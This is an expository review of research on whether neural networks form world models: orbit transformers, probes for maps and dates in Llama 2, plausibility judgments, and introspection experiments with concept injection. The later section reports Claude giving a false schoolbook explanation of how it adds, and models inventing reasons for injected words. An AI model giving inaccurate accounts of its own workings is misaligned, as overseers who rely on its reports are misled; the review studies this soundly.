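*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) traced the failure to choices in the network's design. The first was how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and made every bin a separate token with its own list of 768 numbers that start out random. Two neighbouring bins are therefore as unrelated at first as "mango" and "nail", and the network has to learn from the data which bins are next to each other.

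The network learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's coordinate with a weighted sum of the numbers that represent it in the trained network, and got an R² of 0.86. Plotted with the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit breaks up into four blurry clouds. They call this poor map a "deal breaker", since a network that can't compute distances can't compute an inverse-square law either.

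I doubt that this is the whole explanation. A network that predicts so accurately must represent the geometry somehow, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store the map in a nonlinear form. But they did show that bins make learning harder. In small experiments with sine waves, doubling the number of bins made the gap between the map's R² and a perfect 1 about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data made it only 2.2 times smaller.

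The network can instead take the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors build up when the network's predictions are fed back in, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learns to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

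The most interesting choice is how much of the past the network can see. Newton's method needs only two positions. If the time step Δt is short, then approximately

next = 2 × now − before + a × Δt²

where a is the acceleration, meaning the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. Take a planet on a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). The straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration points towards the sun and adds (−0.040, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199). That is correct to three decimal places.

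Kepler's method uses the shape of the whole orbit. With the sun at the origin, every point (x, y) on an ellipse satisfies

r = p − ux − vy

where r is the distance to the sun, and p, u and v are three numbers that describe the ellipse. Three past positions are enough to calculate them, and more positions average out the noise. The network must then also work out how far along the ellipse the planet will travel in the next time step.

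Liu and colleagues trained transformers that could see different numbers of past positions, and probed them for the force and for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation:

| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these extremes, a longer context made the ellipse easier to read from the network and the force harder to read. Networks with a long context also made better long-range predictions, because a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two points. Choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing one that represented Kepler's ellipse rather than the force.

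This neat result is weaker than the claim that one network learned Kepler's description and the other learned Newton's. An R² of 0.9 isn't low, so each network carries a good deal of information about the other description. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes and didn't intervene, so they haven't shown that either network uses the information the probes find. The force result also follows partly from the prediction task. Rearranging the formula for Newton's method shows that the acceleration is close to a weighted sum of the two input positions and the predicted one, so a network that predicts well from two positions would pass much of this test automatically. The probe could also recover the force's strength, which is better evidence because no weighted sum of those positions gives it.

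Liu and colleagues also used a simpler set-up, with one planet, one time step and a star of fixed mass, while Vafa and colleagues varied all three.

### Did the test erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the original orbit experiment and attributed its result to the test rather than the network. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may overwrite what the researchers want to measure. They instead froze the network and trained a linear probe to predict the force from the activations in its tenth layer. On systems unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same kind of probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of 0.05, and for Jupiter they pointed away from the sun.

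Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the deep layers, while the masses remained as readable as before. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass and the forces covered a narrow range. Their explanation may well account for the poor predictions for our own solar system. It fits the five strange formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those by fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with all sorts of stars.

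Fine-tuning can also make a network appear to represent something it had not learned. One network had failed to learn the dynamics of simulated exploding stars, and a linear probe for the gas's energy was off by 140 per cent on average. After fine-tuning, the error fell to 18 per cent, apparently because the network had learned the new task from scratch.

Internò and colleagues' evidence that the network learned Newton's law is modest. The probe's average error was about 25 per cent, and it did badly on Venus and Uranus. Symbolic regression on its output produced several candidate formulas. The best contains 0.1/r² plus an extra term made of sines, and in another the force grows with distance. These results support the claim that force can be roughly read from the network, but not that the network has learned the inverse-square law.

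The dispute arises partly because the two groups tested different claims. Vafa and colleagues deliberately tested how a network learns new tasks, which is the transfer claim from the first section, while Internò and colleagues tested readout. Both results can be right, because a network can contain a usable trace of the force and still lose it as soon as somebody trains it on something new. The failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the trace was never there.

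An experiment with cities shows how much the result of such a test can depend on the task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, without giving it their coordinates. The network formed a clear map of the world. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. Fine-tuning on angles let it use the new cities in all the other kinds of question, but fine-tuning on distances let it use them only for distances. Someone who had tried only distances might have concluded that the network had no map.

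### When the test is for the wrong model

A network without a Newtonian model may have another model that is just as correct for its task. Liu's blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* compares this to catching a ball, since most people can tell where a ball will land but few do it by solving Newton's equations. The post seems closer to the truth than the paper itself, which describes ellipse fitting as effectively memorising the training distribution. A network that can fit an ellipse to an orbit that wasn't in its training data isn't reproducing a memorised orbit, and for a single planet around a heavy star the ellipse is exactly right. Ellipse fitting fails when several bodies pull on one another, so Liu suggests training on more varied systems if one wants a network to learn about forces.

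If a network fails a test for Newtonian forces, that is only weak evidence that it lacks a world model, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose we think it equally likely that the network uses forces, ellipses or only rules of thumb. Suppose also that the test fails 20 per cent of the time if the network uses forces, 90 per cent if it uses ellipses, and 95 per cent if it uses rules of thumb. After a failure, our credence in forces should drop from 33 to 10 per cent, but our credence that the network uses one of the two correct models, forces or ellipses, should drop only from 67 to 54 per cent.

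The right description of what a network represents might not be in any textbook. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues studied networks trained on video and found that they spread the direction of a movement over dozens of dimensions. The researchers see this as evidence against compact variables like those in a physics engine, but the networks could still make physical predictions. A test for a single "direction" variable might have missed this representation.

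Results about one design, including positive ones, also don't carry over to another. Liu's post says that transformers "learn Kepler's laws", but the evidence comes from newly trained networks that read plain coordinates. Nobody has shown that the original network, with its 7,000 bins, fits ellipses. It may, or it may use a collection of shortcuts that happens to be very accurate.

Results vary with the network's design. In *JEPA-Anything* (2026), a network trained on simulated orbits had internal frequencies that followed Kepler's third law almost perfectly. Under that law, a planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long to orbit it. But the training data follow the law too, so any accurate record of how long each planet takes to orbit would show the same pattern.

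*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) tested four orbit-forecasting networks on changed systems. One network had a mean squared error of 0.10 when the researchers lowered the masses and 0.44 when they raised them, but 104 when there were four planets. Assuming that the four planets stay where they are gives an error of 97, lower than that of any of the networks. The planets in this simulation don't affect one another, so a network that had learned how a single planet moves and could apply that to each planet separately should have had a much lower error, although the four-planet test also changed the mix of masses.

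## Places, dates and plausible events in models trained on text

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned one small domain. Chatbots train on text about nearly everything, including novels, jokes and mistakes, so researchers have looked inside them for checkable facts, such as where a town is, when somebody died, or whether an event could happen.

### A map inside Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the question about world models as literally as they could and tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of openly available language models. They didn't train the models any further. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" through a model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. The scores below are for names left out of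 the fit, using the largest model, which has 70 billion weights:

| Names | How many | What the probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 |
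| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. New York was the hardest, probably because few people write about its individual schools and housing blocks.

A probe can score well here even if the model contains no map. Suppose the activations only record which country a place is in. Fitting the probe uses the true coordinates of thousands of places, so the probe can learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem and tested it by leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give 0.5. For the largest model, this share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was missing from the fit. The probes tended to put a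 missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark count as weak evidence that the geography comes from the model. The results for dates were less affected, and leaving out a whole century barely changed them for historical figures.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for signs that the model uses this information. One neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they gave the model the name of a famous work followed by "was written in 19" and held the neuron at various values, the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried. But when they set the same neuron to zero on ordinary text, only two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year. Most of the others were words in titles or names, so tracking dates may not be the neuron's main function. These experiments are weak evidence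 that the model uses this information, and they don't test the map as a whole. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only to have found "basic ingredients of a world model".

### How much geography is in the words

People mention Lyon and Marseille together more often than Lyon and Osaka. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used such statistics to work out roughly where cities lie relative to one another. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh did the same for Middle-earth with the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. If counting how often place names appear together can produce a map, a probe that finds a map in a language model may show only that the model has learned those counts.

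Barenholtz tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists in *World Properties without World Models*. One comparison used GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single list of 300 numbers, computed from the words that appear near it. Barenholtz averaged these lists over the words in a name, so nothing in the procedure reads the name in context. Another comparison used a list of numbers for each Wikipedia article, which separates places that share a name. The table also includes Pythia, another open language model:

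| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Typical error | North–south order within countries (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word averages | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

For the year of death, the article vectors scored 0.80, close to Llama 2's 0.82. Some of the signal in word vectors has little to do with location itself. For instance, names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of western places to American universities such as Purdue.

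An R² of 0.9 can't show that a model represents locations more precisely than by country. A predictor that is given only a place's country, and always outputs the average position of places in that country, has an R² of at least 0.96, which is higher than even the largest Llama 2 model's.

Llama 2 seems to have some information about where places lie within countries. Barenholtz removed from its activations everything that a weighted sum could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.55 with the true north–south positions within countries. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered this only to 0.46. The article vectors also had an advantage over the language models, because Barenholtz's software specified which place each name referred to and because the vectors came from Wikipedia, the source of the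 lists. Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack a map.

In the harshest test, Barenholtz left out whole continents, and every probe did worse than guessing the average of the true coordinates. A linear probe may be the wrong tool for this test because of how word statistics produce maps, so the result may be weaker evidence against the map than it seems.

For example, suppose we score pairs of seasons by how often writers mention them together, compared with the average. A season paired with itself scores 1, neighbouring seasons score 0, and opposite seasons score −1. Word-vector methods look for coordinates such that multiplying two words' coordinates and adding the products gives their score. Placing winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1) gives every pair the right score. Winter and spring give 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and winter and summer give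 −1. The four points form a ring in calendar order, although the method used only counts of words appearing together.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves a general version of this for word vectors. If how often two words for times or places occur together depends mainly on how far apart those times or places are, the vectors for cyclic times form a circle, those for historical dates form a curved line, and those for places form a curved sheet. The same predictions held in larger models. If Llama 2's map is also a curved sheet, a flat probe fitted to Europe, Asia and Africa could easily put America in the wrong place even if the sheet is accurate. A probe's failure on a continent it wasn't fitted to is therefore only modest evidence against a map.

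In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered chronological and spatial order without training a probe. They used only the output of embedding models, which turn texts into vectors (lists of numbers) for search and similar tasks. The order therefore can't come from a probe's training, but it could still come from word associations.

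Probe scores alone prove little, as the objection from word statistics holds. But structure learned from word statistics can still reflect the world, since writers mention nearby towns together because the towns are near each other.

### Above, below and behind

Imaginary arrangements of objects lack the years of associations that place names have. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 short descriptions of where objects are, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. The descriptions covered 61 objects and six basic relations.

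Linear probes read the relations from the activations almost perfectly, which isn't surprising, since the word "above" is in the prompt. Within a three-dimensional slice of the activations, opposites such as left and right point in nearly opposite directions. The sum of the directions for "above" and "left" lies within 1 degree of the direction for "diagonally above and to the left", and the average gap for the four diagonals is 6 degrees. In the full activation space the average gap is 67 degrees, so this geometry describes only a small part of what the activations contain.

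Tehenan and colleagues then asked the model where the object was, and added one of these directions to its activations just before it answered. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for each of above, below and left, in 79 for right, 62 for in front and 5 for behind. They conclude that the model uses the spatial structure. A simpler explanation is that adding the "above" direction makes the word "above" more likely, whatever the model represents about the object. One could rule this out by asking about a consequence of the edit, such as which of three stacked objects is now at the bottom. The Othello-GPT experiments included a test of this kind, in which flipping one disc in the model's representation changed which moves were legal elsewhere on the board, and the model's predictions changed to match.

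### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. It used sets of sentences that differ in a word or two. A set might describe chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable, because it makes no sense). The paper examined eleven versions of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, with up to 13 billion weights.

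Earlier work had cast doubt on this ability. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found that under certain conditions all the models they tested did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to an impossible sentence, in which a car gets a parking ticket from "the brake", than to sentences that were merely unlikely, presumably because brakes are more closely related to cars.

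Lepori and colleagues looked at activations instead of output probabilities. For every two categories they compared, such as improbable and impossible, they took many pairs of sentences, with one sentence from each category. They subtracted one sentence's activations at the final full stop from the other's, then averaged the differences across pairs to get a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction. They also tested the directions on other researchers' sentences, which described events that were impossible for different reasons. For example, a person born with two wings violates biology, and baking a cake in a freezer violates physics.

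In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions matched or beat sentence probabilities for every pair of categories, but results were mixed in smaller models. The paper gives the accuracies only in charts, but Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 85 per cent even for distinguishing improbable from impossible events, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

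Simple word associations can't explain all of this. The directions distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words and so would have identical GloVe averages. They also worked on sentences like the one about the brake, where the output probabilities are misleading. A model could still get the laptop example right with a fairly shallow rule about what kinds of things can buy others.

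The directions also predicted where people disagree. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to people's answers, using each sentence's position along three of the directions, and predicted the answers for sentences left out of the fit. These are some of their examples for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights:

| Someone is about to … | People who call it possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
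|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations evidently contain graded information about what people think could happen. It is less certain that the models use it. Adding the "impossible" direction made Gemma 2 write about measuring furniture with a telescope, but with the "inconceivable" direction added, Llama 3.2 still described an ordinary event, someone hitting a ball with a bat. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Even a reliable signal for impossibility wouldn't be a model of physics, because a system can detect that an event is impossible without representing why.

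### Structure that stays unused

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), another study led by Lepori, shows that a model can form an accurate structure and then fail to apply it. The researchers placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a grid or line that the models were not shown. The models received a long list in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid, or a list of neighbouring pairs for the line. As in earlier research, the arrangement of the words' activations gradually came to resemble the hidden layout.

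The researchers then asked four open models for a possible next word. The models reliably continued with a neighbouring word when the list was part of their own half-finished reply. They struggled when the same list was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, although the layout in their activations was at least as accurate in that case.

A second task required the models to apply the layout to something new. The prompt gave the list, then examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two rows below it, and then a new word to map. The open models got about 40 per cent right on the small grid. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so difficulty applying the rule explains only part of the failure. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response. Their results don't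 contradict the experiments by Balcells and colleagues, in which models used beliefs they had formed from the prompt, because those models only had to continue the sequence they were given.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did better. The versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 tested had some success with lines but did poorly on grids. The two Gemini models solved the grid task perfectly once they were given the coordinates. These models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The distinction between having a structure and being able to apply it elsewhere will still matter for newer models, because it separates the readout claim from the transfer claim.

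In *LLM world models are mental* (2025), Robertson and Wolff gave language models pulley systems written in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and asked for the mechanical advantage, the number of times the system multiplies the pulling force. Psychologists had long used such systems to study how people picture machines. Robertson and Wolff chose this format because models were unlikely to have trained on it systematically. They describe the result as evidence of "brittle world model use".

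Pulley systems can help test whether a model works out how the rope runs or only counts the pulleys. More pulleys usually mean more mechanical advantage, so a model that only counts them will give estimates that rise with the right answers. But a pulley fixed to the ceiling only changes the rope's direction. Two fixed pulleys in a row therefore have an advantage of 1 (ignoring friction), while a single pulley attached to the load has an advantage of 2. A model has to work out how the rope runs to get such cases right. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, since the model may have misread the code for the drawing.

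### A map of the world or a map of the text

Even if researchers find a detailed map that a language model uses, it could be a map of how people write about places, which happens to resemble the places themselves. This is a new form of the octopus argument, because the model has only ever had access to text.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, approaches this with an idea from the philosophy of mind. Two structures correspond if we can pair up their parts so that relations in one match relations in the other. If the activations for Paris, Lyon and Marseille lie in that order along some direction, they correspond to the cities' order from north to south. But a match alone doesn't show representation, because matches are too easy to find. The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the example of neurons that differ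 slightly in colour. We could probably pair them with objects around their owner so that the shades match some relation among the objects, but nobody would say that the shades represent anything.

Shea therefore counts a correspondence only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this into two conditions. First, the system's processing must respond to the internal relation. The shades of neurons fail this condition because nothing in the brain reacts to them. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal structure matches the outside one. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies. The standard positive example is a rat's place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in one spot. Cells for neighbouring spots are strongly connected, and several theories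 explain how a rat could use those connections to plan a route.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Williams cites an experiment in which Jack Merullo and colleagues took the pattern that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" inside a model and added it while the model was processing other countries. The model then produced "Beijing" for "China", for example, though the edit had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

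The second condition is harder because it depends on what counts as success. Imagine that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Williams argues that training determines which standard applies. Pre-training rewards predicting the likely next word, whether or not it is true. If the model is then trained to give answers that people rate as honest and helpful, truth becomes part of its task. On this view, a chatbot has a stronger claim to represent the world than the pre-trained model it came from, even if both contain the same map. That seems a little generous, since raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

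Beckmann and colleagues argue that the taxi network meets both of Shea's conditions, correspondence and exploitation. The question of whether the network represents the world or the text hardly arises there, because software generated the training routes directly from the street map. Ordinary text differs from the world in many ways, and a test can use those differences. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Williams proposes changing a model's activations to fit either the real relations or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more.

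Yida Chen and colleagues did half of this experiment in 2023. They shifted two models' activations towards or away from a city's true coordinates and asked which country the city was in. Shifts away from the truth clearly made the answers worse, while shifts towards it helped only slightly. As Williams points out, they didn't run the same test with word statistics, so the result is consistent with both readings. Since trained models have little room to improve, it would probably be more informative to reduce the activations' fit to the coordinates and to word statistics by the same amount, and compare how much worse the answers get.

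Another test could use places that nobody writes about. The point 400 kilometres due east of Denver is in Kansas, but the only place named in that description is Denver, which is associated with Colorado. A probe should put the point in Kansas if the model can use a map, and near Denver if it has only word associations. Researchers could then move the encoded position 400 kilometres north and ask the model which state the point is in, what the state's capital is and how cold the winters are. If all the answers changed to fit South Dakota, that would be strong evidence that the model uses a map. If only the state's name changed, the edit would probably have just made that name more likely.

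## What models say about their own workings

When asked how they reached an answer, most chatbots will give a fluent, detailed explanation. To check whether it is true, we need independent evidence of what the network did. Researchers have this evidence for some simple sums.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, using a method described in the section on developers. For 36 + 59, the network follows two paths at once. One path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. The network has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as most people have, and 6 + 9 gives a last digit of 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

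The researchers then asked Claude how it had done the sum. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The trace does contain the sum of 6 and 9, but no step in which the network carries anything.

Such traces are incomplete, so they can't rule out other mechanisms. But an intervention confirmed that the network uses its table of one-digit sums, even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. To complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the network adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the table entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, it predicted 1998.

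Other models add in other ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring, and propose that the models add by manipulating these curves. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, describes a module in Llama 3.1 8B that adds with numbers arranged in circles. None of these models is likely to mention a helix or a circle when asked how it adds.

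A language model's explanation of how it adds can differ from how it actually adds, because it learns the two separately. Training favours any computation that makes the right number follow "36 + 59 =", whether or not a person would recognise the method. The model learns to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the one. Later training on human preferences doesn't fix this, because raters can check whether an explanation is clear and the arithmetic is correct, but not whether the explanation matches the model's activations.

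Suppose a model that adds by carrying would give the schoolbook explanation 95 per cent of the time, and a model that uses any other method would give it 90 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of carrying is then about 1.06, so the explanation is almost worthless as evidence that the model carries. Claude's false explanation is equally poor evidence that it can't really add or only recalls memorised answers, since it would probably have given the same explanation whatever its method.

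The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often give plausible but invented accounts of their own mental processes. In later experiments, researchers swapped the outcome of a choice that participants had just made, and some participants did not notice.

### When a report is evidence

A model can describe itself correctly without examining its own structure. For example, it may call itself a transformer because its training text described it that way. Such a statement is like the reading of a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees, which is correct when the room is at 20 degrees but can't be used to learn the temperature.

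*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A self-report is evidence about the state only if it meets this causal condition, because a report the model would give either way has a likelihood ratio of 1. Lindsey also requires the state to influence the report through a path inside the network. A model that reads its earlier replies and concludes that it keeps talking about bread doesn't meet this requirement, since an outside reader could learn the same thing from the same text.

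A model's accuracy can mislead even when researchers derive the correct answers from its activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples, and found that it could predict the group of new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and found that a simple classifier given only the input words did at least as well. When they used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the larger group. The model may have relied only on what the sentences in each group had in common.

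### Planting a concept

Lindsey tested whether a model's reports causally depend on its internal state by changing the state and checking whether the reports changed too. For example, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a direction that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one, while adding the bread direction to the activations in one layer.

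A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply that reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept word, and identified the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. Without an injection, the released Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

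A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would still produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 5 per cent of the time. Even with that false-alarm rate, a correct report from Opus 4.1 has a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favour of an injection. The absence of a correct report is much less informative, with a ratio of about 0.8, because it occurs in about 80 per cent of trials with an injection and in all or nearly all trials without one.

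Of the nine released models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the others ability was not strongly related to success. Models that had only been pre-trained did no better than chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 20 per cent figure is a poor guide to current ones.

The wording of the question matters a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes in 20 per cent of trials with no injection and 42 per cent of trials with one. A "yes" was therefore only about twice as likely with an injection as without. Two of the 50 replies with an injection showed any sign that the model had noticed the injected concept.

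In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had added the concept of bread to its activations before the word appeared, the model more often claimed to have meant it. Adding the concept after the word had no such effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state. But it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, when the real reason was Lindsey's edit, so its explanation deserves much less trust than its claim about intention.

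### Noticing something without knowing what

Several groups repeated the main experiment with open models in 2026. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large ones, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used models that can also read images. The figures below are for each model's best settings, except that Lederman and Mahowald averaged over several injection strengths and left out incoherent replies:

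| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54% | 14% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | 13% | 0 in 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 35% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3% | none |

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that their two models detect that something has happened without identifying what it was. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Its wrong guesses usually came about 12 words into the reply, while for injections in one layer the right word appeared only after about 43. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model reported injections almost as often but, for injections in later layers, mentioned the right concept much less often. The continuing injection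 probably raises the word's likelihood until the model produces it. The "above" direction in the spatial experiments had the same problem.

Even a simple report that an injection occurred needs careful controls. At one of the settings where Qwen3-235B did well, 29 per cent of the time it also claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent of its coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so its reports at that setting still carry some real signal. At many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

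*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections can push small open models towards answering "yes" in general, even when asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B distinguished trials with an injection from those without one with 75 per cent accuracy under one prompt. Adding a document in favour of introspection reduced its accuracy to 38 per cent, largely because the model then reported an injection in 97 per cent of the trials without one.

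Singh and colleagues tested what the models detect. They added trials that left the activations alone but included a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added a tampered prompt as a third possible answer, Llama did about as well as chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues think this is because the models are sensitive to anything irregular. They could not test Claude in the same way, because only Anthropic can edit its activations.

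When one of these models reports an injected thought, we should be more confident that something unusual is happening in the network, but the report is poor evidence of what, because several different causes can produce it. Singh and colleagues also point out that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large could pass such tests without any self-monitoring. This objection matters less when the reports are used as evidence about a network's state than when they are used to show that models introspect, since a simple rule can reliably detect a change in that state.

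### Where the "no" comes from

Uzay Macar, Lindsey and others traced how models detect an injected concept in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In Gemma 3 27B, some features in later layers promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates features in earlier layers, which suppress the features that promote "no". Naming the concept relies largely on different parts of the network.

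The pre-trained version of Gemma could not distinguish the two kinds of trial, and said yes in about 40 per cent of both. In another model, OLMo 3.1, the ability appeared during a stage of post-training that contrasts better answers with worse ones. Post-training also trains models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

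The edit makes a denial much more informative. Before it, the model said no in 89.2 per cent of trials with an injection and 100 per cent of trials without one, a ratio of 0.89. Afterwards the figures were 36.2 and 92.7 per cent, a ratio of 0.39. A standard chatbot's denial that anything is going on inside it may therefore largely reflect how its developers trained it to talk.

Information can be present in a model's activations without appearing in its report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) made various changes to the computations of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. The models' answers ranked an altered run above an unaltered one with probability 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet probes on two of the models detected the change from the activations with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy. One model always gave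 the same yes-or-no answer but was less confident in it when Ferrara had altered something, so it scored 0.647 when measured by its confidence instead of its answers.

This is a clear example of readout without use. It doesn't contradict the positive results, which mostly come from larger models and injected concepts, but it shows that one can't assume the ability exists. Training can supply the ability. A model that Ferrara trained to report one kind of edit correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, although the edits used directions absent from its training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to name injected concepts and then named "volcano", which was not among its training examples.

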